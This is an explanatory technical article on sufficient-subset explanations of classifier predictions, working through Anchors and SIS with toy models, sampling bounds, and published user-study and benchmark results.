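# Comparing Anchors, SIS and gradient-based search on explanation size, faithfulness and runtime

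## What does it mean to explain a prediction by a subset of its input?

Anchors, SIS (sufficient input subsets) and gradient-based search each explain a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by finding a small part of the input, such as a few words of a review or a patch of a photograph, that should be enough on its own to produce the prediction. Gradient-based search dates from 2017, Anchors from 2018 and SIS from 2019. The methods search in different ways and often return different parts of the same input, so researchers compare them on how small the part is, how well the prediction survives changes to everything else, and how long the search takes. These comparisons depend on the definition of "enough", and researchers use more than one.

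The models here are classifiers, functions f that take an input x with n features and output one of a fixed list of classes. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the columns of a table. An explanation of one prediction is "local" because it concerns a single input, and "post-hoc" because it is computed after training and leaves the model unchanged. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets a classifier accept or reject papers. If a rejected author asks why, one possible answer is that the paper has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that the system rejects every such paper whatever else is in it.

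Many other explanation tools score each feature's importance. The journal's answer is instead a condition that anyone with access to the classifier can test by changing the rest of the paper.

### Keeping some features and changing the rest

A set S of features of an input x is a sufficient subset if the prediction stays the same when the features in S keep their actual values and the remaining features are given other values. The remaining features are called the complement of S, and the values put into them are called replacement values.

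Researchers who work on explanations with mathematical guarantees usually call such a set a sufficient reason. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give "prime implicant explanation" and "abductive explanation" as other names. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, reserved "sufficient reason" for sets that would fail the test if any feature were removed, but much of the later work applies it to any set that passes.

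A toy model makes the definition concrete. It has five yes/no features, a to e, and this rule:

f = yes if (a and b) or (c and d and e), otherwise no

The input to explain has all five features equal to 1, so the model outputs yes. If a and b stay at 1, the first bracket is true whatever the other features are, so {a, b} is sufficient. The set {c, d, e} is also sufficient, because keeping those three features at 1 makes the second bracket true for any values of a and b. The set {a} is not sufficient, because the output becomes no if b and any one of c, d and e are 0.

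One prediction can have several sufficient subsets, even ones with no feature in common. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) describe an admissions classifier that rejects an applicant. A failed essay and a failed interview are together enough for the rejection. So are a failed interview, an SAT score below 1450 and a medium grade average.

A sufficient subset also does not show which features must change to alter the prediction. In the toy model, switching off only feature a leaves the output at yes, because c, d and e still satisfy the second bracket. Changing the output to no requires switching off a feature in each bracket.

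### What goes into the complement

So far the complement could take any values, but few practical methods check all of them. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) compare Anchors, SIS and gradient-based search directly and sort existing practice into three kinds of test. In these tests, mix(S, z) denotes the input that agrees with x on S and with some other input z on the complement.

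**Baseline sufficiency** uses one fixed replacement input z, the baseline:

f(mix(S, z)) = f(x)

The baseline can be all zeros for an image, or the mask token for a language model, which is a special symbol that stands in for hidden words during training. The main advantage of this test is that it needs only one run of the model, but the result holds only for that baseline z. In the toy model, {a} fails against an all-zero baseline but passes against one in which b is 1.

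**Probabilistic sufficiency** draws z at random from a distribution D and asks for the prediction to hold with at least some probability δ:

Pr[ f(mix(S, z)) = f(x) ] ≥ δ

(Bassan, Eliav and Gur write the same threshold as 1 − δ.) Suppose a fair coin flip sets each feature outside S. With S = {a}, the output stays yes if b is 1, which has probability 1/2, or if c, d and e are all 1, which has probability 1/8. Both happen with probability 1/16, so the probability of a yes is 1/2 + 1/8 − 1/16 = 9/16. With the empty set, where every feature is random, it is 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/32 = 11/32. The set {a} is therefore sufficient at δ = 1/2 but not at δ = 0.9.

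These probabilities depend on both the model and the distribution. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, make this explicit by including the distribution, which they call the context, as an input to the definition. If each feature of the toy model equals 1 nine times in ten instead of half the time, {a} preserves the answer with probability 0.97, and even the empty set does so with probability 0.95. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, argue for drawing the features outside S from the distribution of real data, given the values in S, so that the test inputs are realistic. Under this choice, if a and b always agree in the data, a = 1 implies b = 1, so {a} alone is sufficient with certainty even though the model's rule needs both.

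An explanation can be much smaller if it is allowed a small chance of failing to preserve the prediction. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) give an example in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* with 1,000 yes/no features. The first feature has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1 each, and the output is yes when the weights of the features set to 1 add up to at least 1,250. When every feature is 1, an explanation needs 251 features to guarantee the output: the first one and any 250 of the others. But if the other 999 features are set by fair coin flips, the first feature alone preserves the output with probability above 0.999999, because about 500 of the others will be 1 and only 250 need to be.

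**Robust sufficiency** demands that the prediction hold for every z in a stated range R:

f(mix(S, z)) = f(x) for every z in R

If R contains all possible inputs, a subset that passes this test also passes the other two. For images, R is usually much smaller, for example all inputs in which no pixel differs from its actual value by more than some ε. Passing the test then implies little about the other two. With ε = 0.12, the value that Bassan and colleagues use for images, a pixel whose actual value is 1 never drops below 0.88, so the test doesn't include inputs where that pixel is zero. A subset can therefore be robustly sufficient in that range and still fail against an all-zero baseline.

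The table below shows the test results for the toy model when all five features are 1. In the robust column, the features outside the subset take every combination of 0 and 1.

| Subset kept | Size | Probability of yes under coin flips | All-zero baseline | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 11/32 | fails | fails |
| {a} | 1 | 9/16 | fails | fails |
| {c, d} | 2 | 5/8 | fails | fails |
| {a, b} | 2 | 1 | passes | passes |
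| {a, c, d} | 3 | 3/4 | fails | fails |
| {c, d, e} | 3 | 1 | passes | passes |
| all five | 5 | 1 | passes | passes |

The last two columns agree because switching a feature from 1 to 0 can never change this model's answer from no to yes, so the all-zero baseline is the worst case. Few real classifiers have this property.

### Two senses of "smallest"

The full input is always sufficient for its own prediction but explains nothing, so the goal is to find a small sufficient subset. "Small" can mean two things. A sufficient subset is subset-minimal if removing any one or more of its features makes it insufficient. It is cardinality-minimal if no sufficient subset has fewer features. In the toy model, {a, b} is both. The set {c, d, e} is only subset-minimal, because all three features are needed to complete the second bracket but {a, b} is smaller. The set {a, b, c} is neither, because it remains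 sufficient without c.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) gives a simple procedure for finding a subset-minimal set under the robust test. The procedure starts from the full input and goes through the features one at a time, dropping a feature if the rest are still sufficient and keeping it otherwise, so n features take n checks. The result depends on the order. If the procedure starts with a, it drops a and then b, can drop nothing else, and returns {c, d, e}. If it starts with c, it drops c, d and e and returns {a, b}. Finding a cardinality-minimal set is computationally much harder and generally infeasible for large neural networks.

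Even a cardinality-minimal explanation need not be unique. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that the number of minimal sufficient subsets for one input can grow exponentially with the number of features. For example, if a model takes a majority vote of 21 binary features and all of them are 1, any 11 features guarantee the prediction but no 10 do, so there are 352,716 sufficient subsets of the smallest size. A method that returns one of them gives a correct explanation, but its choice of subset is arbitrary.

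Under the probabilistic test, subset-minimal sets can look odd. In the toy model with δ = 3/4, {a, c, d} qualifies because it reaches exactly 3/4 and each of its smaller subsets stays at 5/8 or below. The set completes neither bracket, but it passes because b and e each have an even chance of completing one. A reader would be wrong to take it for a rule the model follows.

### When adding a feature destroys sufficiency

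Under robust sufficiency, adding features to a sufficient subset leaves it sufficient. Suppose S is sufficient and T contains S. Every input reachable by keeping T and changing the rest is also reachable by keeping S and changing the rest, since the changes allowed under S include leaving the extra features of T at their actual values. (The range has to include the actual values, as any range centred on x does.) All those inputs passed when S was tested, so T is sufficient too. This property, monotonicity, makes the drop-one-at-a-time procedure reliable, because once no single feature can be dropped, no group of features can be dropped either.

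Baseline sufficiency does not have this property. For example, suppose a model has two yes/no features, a and b, and outputs yes when a = b. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

- With nothing kept, the test input is (0, 0) and the output is yes, so the empty set is sufficient.
- With {a} kept, the test input is (1, 0) and the output is no. Keeping {b} fails in the same way.
- With both kept, the input is back to (1, 1) and the output is yes.

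A search that starts from the full input and drops one feature at a time stops immediately and returns {a, b}, because neither {a} nor {b} passes the baseline test. A search that starts from the empty set and adds features until the test passes also stops immediately, and returns the empty set. Both answers meet the definition, though one includes every feature and the other includes none. The robust test over all inputs accepts only {a, b}. This seems right, since the empty set passes the baseline test only because (0, 0) happens to be in the same class as the input.

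Probabilistic sufficiency fails in the same way. Arenas and colleagues give a decision tree over three yes/no features in which the input (1, 1, 1) gets a yes. The probabilities they report fit only one rule: the output is no when exactly two features are 1, and yes otherwise. If coin flips set the features that are not kept, the empty set preserves the answer with probability 5/8, because five of the eight possible inputs get a yes. The probability falls to 1/2 when any one or two features are kept, and rises to 1 when all three are. At δ = 5/8, the full input therefore looks minimal if one only tries dropping single features, although the empty set is also sufficient. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that averaging the probability over all inputs x removes the problem, because the average never falls as the subset grows. This guarantee does not hold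 for explanations of a single prediction, which Anchors, SIS and gradient-based search set out to give.

### Size, faithfulness and runtime

Comparisons of explanation methods report size, faithfulness and runtime. Explanation size is the number of features in the subset, or their share of the input. The faithfulness score is the share of test inputs whose subset passes a stated sufficiency test, so a method can have separate scores for the baseline, probabilistic and robust tests. Runtime is the average time the method takes to produce one subset.

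A faithfulness score of 90% means that nine in ten subsets passed the test, regardless of how narrowly the others failed. It is easily confused with a probability of 90% for a single subset.

Explanations should be small because people have to read them. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 work for the view that more than nine features are probably too many. But there is a trade-off between size and faithfulness, as Wang and colleagues also note. A method that always returned the full input would score 100% on every faithfulness test but give the largest possible explanations, while one that always returned the empty set would give the smallest and usually score poorly.

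The faithfulness score of empty explanations depends on the test. Suppose all 32 inputs of the five-feature model are equally common and the baseline is all zeros. The model outputs "no" on the baseline, so the empty set passes the baseline test for all 21 inputs with the prediction "no". A method that always returns the empty set, without using the model, therefore scores 66% on baseline faithfulness. Under the coin-flip test with δ = 0.9, the same explanations score zero.

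## How does Anchors find a rule?

Anchors looks for a subset that passes the probabilistic test and presents it as an if-then rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) illustrate the method with a model that labels reviews positive or negative. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model predicts positive. Finding a rule only requires running the model on altered inputs, so Anchors works for any classifier, without access to its weights or gradients.

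### Precision and coverage

A rule A is a list of conditions that are all true of the input x, such as "the word 'bad' is present" or "age is between 28 and 37". Testing it requires a perturbation distribution D, which is a recipe for generating altered versions z of x. Precision is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the rule holds. Coverage is the probability that the rule holds for an altered input in the first place:

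prec(A) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) ], with z drawn from D among the inputs that satisfy A

cov(A) = Pr[ z satisfies A ], with z drawn from D

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. This is probabilistic sufficiency with the threshold written as τ. In Anchors, δ instead stands for the chance of a mistaken estimate. Nobody can compute the precision of a rule exactly for a realistic model, so the method estimates it from random samples, and samples can be lucky. The requirement is therefore

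Pr[ prec(A) ≥ τ ] ≥ 1 − δ

with δ = 0.05. These are separate allowances. A precision of 0.95 lets the prediction change for one altered input in twenty. On top of that, δ = 0.05 leaves a chance of up to one in twenty that the samples misled and the true precision is below 0.95. Even a correctly certified rule can fail on particular inputs, and later formal checks of anchors look for such failures.

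Many rules can qualify, including the one that fixes the whole input, so Anchors aims for the qualifying rule with the highest coverage. This favours short rules, because adding a condition never raises coverage. The shortest rule doesn't always have the highest coverage, though, because one condition on a rare value can exclude more inputs than two conditions on common values. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) points out that, for text, the official code minimises the number of words instead. Coverage can take a lot of computation, and often there is no collection of documents to compute it from.

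### How the other features change

Precision depends on D, which differs by type of data. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the values of the features named in the rule and copy all the other values from one row of a validation dataset. The copied values are consistent with each other because they come from the same row, but they may be inconsistent with the kept values.

Seldon's *Anchors*, a documentation page for its open-source library Alibi, describes dividing each numerical feature into ranges, such as ten with equal numbers of people. A condition on age then keeps the age within its range instead of fixing it at its actual value. This departs slightly from the definition of a sufficient subset, and it means that even a rule with a condition on every feature can fall short of τ. In that case, Alibi returns the highest-coverage rule it found, even though that rule does not reach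 τ.

For text, the 2018 paper describes replacing words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, with similar words more likely to be chosen. Lopardo and colleagues found that, by default, the official code instead replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder for an unknown word, with probability 1/2. The released version lacks the similar-word option. Alibi offers both methods and can also use a language model to choose the replacement words.

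For images, Anchors divides the picture into superpixels, which are larger units than pixels. It keeps the superpixels in the rule and covers the rest with another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a photograph that the Inception-V3 network classified as a beagle. The rule consisted of several parts of the dog, and the network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% for composites in which the dog was under water or had a human body. Alibi can instead fill each superpixel outside the rule with its average colour.

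A rule can show a model's faults as well as its sensible behaviour. A system that answers questions about pictures replied "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

### Growing rules one condition at a time

A sentence of 30 words has more than a billion subsets, so Anchors can't test them all. It builds rules from the bottom up with a beam search, which keeps a shortlist of B rules instead of a single one. Ribeiro and colleagues use B = 10. The search starts from the empty rule and repeats these steps:

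1. Extend every rule on the shortlist by one more condition that is true of x.
2. Discard the extended rules whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far.
3. Keep the B remaining rules with the highest estimated precision as the new shortlist.
4. Check which of them meet the precision requirement, and record the one with the highest coverage if it beats the current best.

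The search stops when step 2 leaves no candidates. Discarding rules this early is safe, because adding conditions can never raise their coverage again.

Step 3 takes the most computation. With ten rules and n features, there can be almost 10n candidates per round, and every sample requires running the model. If each candidate got the same number of samples, most of them would go to rules that are clearly bad. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler wants to find the best of several slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine. A pull generates one altered input that satisfies the rule and runs the model on it, and the reward is 1 if the prediction is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

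Anchors chooses which candidate rules to sample using KL-LUCB, an algorithm from *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013). KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's true precision. To find a single best rule, it compares two candidates at each step, the leader, which has the highest observed precision, and the challenger, which has the highest upper limit among the others. If the challenger's upper limit is at most ε above the leader's lower limit, the algorithm returns the leader. Otherwise it draws one more sample for each of the two and updates their intervals. Clearly worse candidates soon stop receiving samples.

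The returned rule's precision is within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ. KL-LUCB fills a shortlist of B rules by comparing the weakest rule in the leading group with the strongest rule outside it. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε = 0.1, which is loose for a threshold of 0.95, because a rule with precision 0.88 can replace one with 0.97. Such a mistake does less harm with a shortlist of ten rules than with one.

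### The search on the five-feature model

The toy model is (a and b) or (c and d and e). All five features are again 1, and a fair coin flip sets each feature outside the rule. The empty rule has precision 11/32, so the search has to add conditions.

The first round has five candidates. The rules {a} and {b} have precision 9/16, and {c}, {d} and {e} have 7/16. None reaches 0.95, and all five go onto the shortlist, which has room for ten. The second round produces ten pairs, which also fit. The pair {a, b} has precision 1 and the other nine have 5/8, so {a, b} becomes the best anchor, with a coverage of 1/4. Every rule with three conditions covers only 1/8 of inputs, so the third round has no candidates and the search returns {a, b}. It never tests {c, d, e}, which is also sufficient but covers half as many inputs.

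A shortlist of one rule makes the search greedy and the outcome less certain. With ε = 0.1, KL-LUCB picks a or b first with probability at least 0.95, because the other features have precision 0.125 lower. The search then adds the missing half of the pair and returns {a, b}. But Alibi's defaults for tables, listed in Seldon's *anchor tabular distributed*, are a shortlist of one and a tolerance of 0.15. With that tolerance, the search can pick c first. All four ways of extending {c} have precision 5/8, so the search could next choose {a, c} and then add b to get {a, b, c}. This rule has precision 1 and meets the definition of an anchor, but c is unnecessary. The guarantee in Anchors covers precision but does not ensure that the rule is subset-minimal.

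### Why borderline rules are slow

The number of samples needed to certify a rule depends mostly on how far its precision lies above τ. A standard bound shows why. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, state it for yes/no samples: if the true rate is μ, the chance that N samples show a rate of x or more, for x above μ, is at most exp(−N · kl(x, μ)), where

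kl(x, μ) = x log(x/μ) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − μ))

The function kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are and gives KL-LUCB the first part of its name. To certify that a rule with observed precision p is above τ, the bound for μ = τ has to fall to δ, which requires

N ≥ log(1/δ) / kl(p, τ)

For τ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3.0 and the sample sizes are as follows.

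| Observed precision | Samples needed, about |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 59 |
| 0.98 | 250 |
| 0.97 | 610 |
| 0.96 | 2,700 |

For the first row, if the true precision were only 0.95, the probability of 59 agreements in a row would be 0.95 to the power 59, or about 0.049. Further down the table, halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of samples.

These figures assume one rule and a sample size fixed in advance. KL-LUCB compares many rules and recalculates its intervals after every draw, so there are more chances for an interval to miss the true value, and the intervals have to be wider. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (Aziz, Anderton and colleagues, 2018) restates a version that replaces log(1/δ) with log(k·m·t^γ/δ), where m is the number of candidates, t counts the rounds of sampling, and k and γ are constants. The source code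 of Seldon's Alibi uses a slightly larger expression, which comes to about 13 instead of 3 for five candidates in the first round. An interval of the same width therefore takes more than four times as many samples, and this multiple grows as sampling continues.

Ties also slow the search. In the greedy search on the toy model, a and b are equally good, but KL-LUCB can't stop until both intervals are narrow enough to satisfy ε. With Alibi's constants, this takes several thousand samples of each. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that separating two close candidates can require very many samples, and suggest increasing ε or δ or capping the total. Later variants of Anchors aim to reduce the computation in other ways.

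Alibi also relaxes the final check by accepting a rule once the observed precision is at least τ and the lower limit is above τ − 0.05. With τ = 0.95, the simple bound implies that a rule with observed precision 0.96 needs about 120 samples instead of 2,700, but those samples only support a true precision above 0.90. Two programs that run Anchors with the same τ can therefore differ in runtime and in the precision they guarantee.

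### Do the rules help people?

Ribeiro and colleagues judged explanations by whether a person who had read one could predict the model's output on new inputs. They compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, which approximates the model near x with a linear formula and shows the user the weights of the most important features.

The first experiment used simulated users and covered three tabular datasets (income, rearrest after prison, and loan defaults), with three models for each: logistic regression, 400 boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each simulated user read one explanation and applied it to a separate test set. With anchors, the user predicted only where the rule held and was right 93.4% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and model. A user who applied LIME's formula to every input was right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. Two of the nine anchor averages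 fell slightly below 95%. This can happen because τ applies to altered inputs, and the test set contained real ones.

Anchors had high precision but low coverage. On average, a single anchor applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test set. When the researchers restricted LIME to its most confident cases, using a cut-off tuned on the test set to match the precision of anchors, LIME covered more inputs in five of the nine combinations and anchors covered more in four. Real users could not tune the cut-off this way. Choosing several anchors with little overlap raised coverage considerably. For the boosted trees on the rearrest data, one random anchor covered 4.8% of inputs on average, while ten anchors chosen for low overlap covered about 50%.

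The second experiment had 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They first looked at ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second. Before and after each round, they predicted the model's output for ten random test cases and could answer "I don't know". Each student used anchors for either the income or the rearrest data and LIME for the other. They then did a similar task with 20 questions about each of two pictures, with one explanation per picture. The table gives the results without an explanation, with one LIME explanation and with one anchor, in that order.

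| Task | Correct when they answered | Share answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55 / 68 / 100% | 80 / 89 / 43% | 30 / 29 / 13 |
| Rearrest | 83 / 98 / 98% | 64 / 55 / 25% | 36 / 25 / 14 |
| Picture 1 | 62 / 58 / 93% | 40 / 72 / 32% | 19 / 9 / 5 |
| Picture 2 | 68 / 76 / 99% | 31 / 54 / 27% | 14 / 11 / 4 |

Students with anchors worked faster and were rarely wrong, mainly because they gave no answer when the rule did not apply. On the income task, students who saw one LIME explanation answered roughly 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly. Those who saw one anchor answered 43% correctly and none wrongly. Anchors are the better choice if a confident mistake is worse than no answer, but LIME users got more cases right on all four tasks. With a second explanation, anchors lost their lead in precision on the income data, at 87% against 90% for LIME. In a poll,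 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

The study is weaker evidence that short explanations are better than long ones, because the two kinds it compared were similar in length. The anchors had one to five conditions, and the LIME explanations had at most five terms. They differed in form, since a rule includes the conditions under which it applies, which a list of weights doesn't. The students also never saw a rule made of superpixels, because the picture tasks used rules about the words of the question. The results therefore support short rules about words or table columns, but don't show whether a smaller patch of an image helps anyone predict a model's behaviour.

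### Overly specific rules and unrealistic inputs

Some predictions have no short anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues show a person from the income data for whom the model predicted a high salary with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to this input flips the prediction, so the anchor needs nine of the person's twelve features. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else, and the reader learns little from it except that the case is close to the decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful here. Average explanation size therefore depends partly on how many borderline inputs a test set contains.

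The researchers also concede that realistic perturbations are hard to design, and that their image perturbations give some insight into individual images but don't let users compare explanations across images. Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input. The researchers think this is unlikely because of the precision requirement, and would alert the user if it happened. They did not test how sensitive the results are to B, ε and δ.

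### Which words Anchors picks

Lopardo and colleagues analysed mathematically which words end up in an anchor. To make this tractable, they replaced the beam search with an exhaustive search over all subsets, and studied models that receive a text as word counts, weighted so that rarer words count more. The exhaustive search and the official code chose very similar words on short restaurant reviews, but agreed less on longer reviews from Yelp.

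A model might output "positive" when a review contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad". If all three words are present, the exhaustive search always selects "good" alone, which matches the choice of {a, b} over {c, d, e} in the toy model. It also never includes a word that the model ignores, but the official code sometimes does. In 100 runs on one review, four anchors included the word "indie", although its coefficient in the model was zero.

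Anchors can leave a word that the model needs out of the rule if the text repeats that word. Suppose a model requires both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs five times, the probability that random replacement removes all five copies is 1/32, or about 3%. The rule "good" alone then has a precision of about 97%, which is above the 95% threshold. With four copies, the probability is 1/16, so the precision is below 95% and the anchor has to include "very". In experiments with the official code, the rule also changed between four and five copies.

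For linear models, the analysis shows that Anchors adds the words with the largest positive product of coefficient and rarity weight until the precision is high enough. Near a given input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model whose coefficients are the network's partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each word's entry in the input increases. Lopardo and colleagues therefore predicted that anchors for neural networks would consist of the words with the largest product of partial derivative and rarity weight.

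They tested this on networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers and three sets of reviews. For each review, they compared the anchor with an equally long list of the top words by derivative, and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for reviews on which the network's confidence was below 75%. When the network is very confident, many rules pass the test and the official code chooses among them more or less at random, so the overlap is lower and repeated runs can return different words.

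The derivatives take far less computation than the search, so they can quickly approximate an anchor for models like these if the user has access to the model's gradients. The networks in the test were fairly simple and ignored word order, and Lopardo and colleagues only conjecture that the link holds for other differentiable models. They repeated the test for the 3-layer network on 50 restaurant reviews, with a language model filling in the replaced words. The overlap was again high, at 0.83, but the search took ten times as long and the anchors were longer.

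## How does SIS find a sufficient subset?

SIS starts from the full input and removes features, whereas Anchors adds them. Anchors tests a rule by sampling many replacement values for the features outside it. SIS uses one fixed set of replacement values, so one run of the model is enough to tell whether a subset passes. Carter, Mueller and colleagues designed SIS to work with any model whose output can be computed, with or without access to gradients (*What made you do this?*, 2019).

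### The threshold and the three conditions

In SIS, f(x) is a number, such as the probability that the model gives to a class. The decision to explain is that this number is at least some threshold τ. A subset S is sufficient if

f(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S keeps the features in S at their actual values and gives every other feature its replacement value. This is baseline sufficiency with a demand for confidence added. The threshold has a different meaning from the τ in Anchors, where 0.95 is the share of altered inputs that must keep the prediction. In SIS, τ = 0.95 means that the model's output must reach 0.95 on one altered input.

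SIS replaces a feature with its average in the data, such as the average pixel value or the average word embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model). Carter and colleagues wanted replacement values that carry little information. To test this, they replaced a random word in a beer review 10,000 times, either with the average embedding or with a randomly drawn word. Both changed the model's output by about −0.0007 on average, while using zeros or a padding symbol, or deleting the word, had larger effects. But this test altered one word at a time. SIS usually replaces more than nine words in ten, and a model may treat a review made almost entirely of average embeddings quite differently.

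Since one input can have several sufficient subsets, SIS looks for a collection of them that have no features in common. The collection should meet three conditions:

1. Every subset in it is sufficient.
2. Every subset in it is subset-minimal.
3. The features outside the whole collection are not sufficient on their own.

### Removing features until none are left

An exact search for such a collection is infeasible when there are many features. SIS approximates it with three procedures:

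1. BackSelect ranks the features. It tries replacing each remaining feature on its own, then permanently replaces the one whose loss leaves f highest. It repeats this until no features remain, and records the order.
2. FindSIS builds a subset. It starts with every feature replaced and restores them in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, until f reaches τ. The restored features are the subset.
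3. SIScollection replaces all the features in that subset and runs the first two procedures on the rest. It stops when the remaining features no longer reach τ.

BackSelect keeps removing features after f first falls below τ because f can recover later, since baseline sufficiency is not monotone. The 2019 paper shows this for a handwritten 9 with τ = 0.7. As BackSelect removed pixels, the network's confidence dropped below the threshold, then rose above it again. Stopping at the first drop would have returned a subset with a confidence of 0.700, whereas the full run found a smaller one with 0.704.

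Working backwards also helps with features that matter only in combination. In the five-feature model, (a and b) or (c and d and e), no single feature produces a yes when the others are 0, so a search that adds one feature at a time has no basis for its first choice. BackSelect avoids this problem by testing each feature while the features it combines with are still present.

### An unlucky tie on the five-feature model

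Suppose again that all five features are 1 and the replacement values are 0. Let f be 1 for yes and 0 for no, with τ = 1. Several removals often leave f equally high, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. According to its documentation, seqgra, a software package that includes SIS, breaks ties by removing the feature in the first position. BackSelect then proceeds as follows.

| Features still present | Removals that keep the yes | Feature removed |
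|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | any one | a |
| b, c, d, e | b | b |
| c, d, e | none | c |
| d, e | none | d |
| e | none | e |

FindSIS restores e, then d, then c. The output then becomes yes, so FindSIS returns {c, d, e}. SIScollection then sets those three features to 0. The output is still yes because of a and b, so a second run of FindSIS returns {a, b}, and the search ends.

The first subset is subset-minimal but larger than the second. If the first removal had been c, d or e, {a, b} would have come first. With random tie-breaking, this happens three times in five. A study that computes only one subset per input can therefore report a larger explanation size than necessary, even though SIS would have found the smaller subset on its next run.

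Ties are less common when a model outputs probabilities, but SIS may still not return the smallest subset first. Carter and colleagues consider models whose output is the highest of several scores, each computed from its own group of features. If each group reaches τ only when complete, SIS returns the groups in order of score, highest first. So if {c, d, e} gave a probability of 0.99 and {a, b} gave 0.95, SIS would return {c, d, e} first under any tie-breaking rule.

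### What the two propositions leave open

Proposition 1 in the 2019 paper establishes that no single feature can be removed from a returned subset without losing sufficiency, and that no smaller sufficient set appeared during the BackSelect run that produced it. This is because if one more removal had left f at τ or above, BackSelect would have made such a removal, and FindSIS would have stopped at the smaller set.

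This is weaker than the second condition, because removing several features together might still work. Suppose a model has three features, p, q and r, and τ = 0.9. With all three present, f is 1. With two present, f is 0.4 for {q, r} and 0.3 for the other pairs. For p alone, f is 0.95, and for q alone, r alone or no features, it is 0.2 or less. BackSelect removes p first, because removing p leaves the highest output, so it never tests {p}. SIS returns all three features, although p alone is enough.

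For linear models, SIS meets all three conditions if the model's output on the replacement input is below τ. The first subset then consists of the features with the largest contributions, where a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from its average. Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar rule for the words that Anchors picks.

Proposition 2 guarantees that replacing every feature in the collection brings the output below τ, unless the collection includes the whole input. The collection must therefore contain some of the evidence for the decision. (The printed pseudocode leaves the last subset out of the list it returns. This looks like a mistake, because the guarantee depends on that subset, and an example in seqgra's documentation includes it.) But the collection doesn't list every sufficient subset, because its members cannot overlap. In the earlier majority vote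 of 21 features, SIS with zeros as replacements returns a single set of 11 features. The other ten matter just as much, but SIS stops there because they are not a majority.

Both propositions hold only for the chosen replacement values.

### Default decisions get no explanation

SIS returns nothing if the model's output on the replacement input reaches the threshold. FindSIS starts with every feature replaced, so the test passes before FindSIS restores any of them. Carter and colleagues regard such a prediction as a default decision that the model would make for many inputs, and they argue that it is hard to say what in a particular x is responsible for it.

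In the five-feature model with zeros as replacements, SIS can't explain any of the 21 inputs predicted "no". It also returns nothing for the input (1, 1) with replacement (0, 0) in the model that outputs "yes" when a = b, even though changing either feature alone would reverse the answer.

If a model picks the more likely of two classes, it always assigns the fully replaced input to one of them, and SIS cannot explain predictions of that class. A higher threshold solves this when the model gives neither class a high probability for the fully replaced input. The seqgra documentation recommends checking that the model's output for this input is uninformative.

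### Known DNA patterns and human-selected sentences

A sufficient subset passes its test by construction, so evidence that SIS finds something meaningful has to come from outside the model. Carter and colleagues looked for this evidence in biology, using transcription factors, which are proteins that control genes by binding to DNA. Each factor favours a short pattern of bases called a motif. They trained a convolutional neural network on each of 422 datasets, each about one transcription factor, to predict whether the protein binds to a sequence of 101 bases. They then ran SIS on the sequences with the top 10% of predictions, using an equal mix of the four bases as the replacement value.

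They then measured the KL divergence between the subsets and the known motifs in JASPAR, a public database. The SIS subsets were closer to the motifs than those from LIME, integrated gradients (which adds up the model's gradients on a path from a baseline to the input) and a method that replaces one feature at a time (p ≤ 0.00001 for each comparison). SIS does not require the bases in a subset to be next to each other, yet for one protein the subsets formed two clusters of short sequences that matched different aspects of the motif. The comparison assumes that an accurate network has learned the motif. If a network had relied on something else, a correct explanation would have scored badly.

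For beer reviews, the reference came from people, who may judge a review differently from the model. A recurrent network predicted the aroma rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and SIS explained predictions of at least 0.85. The median subset contained 3.9% of the text. Annotators had marked the sentences about aroma in 994 reviews, so the researchers could also run the network on those sentences alone. In one review the output stayed almost exactly at 0.900. In another it fell from 0.928 to about 0.62, so the marked sentences were not enough to reach the 0.85 threshold.

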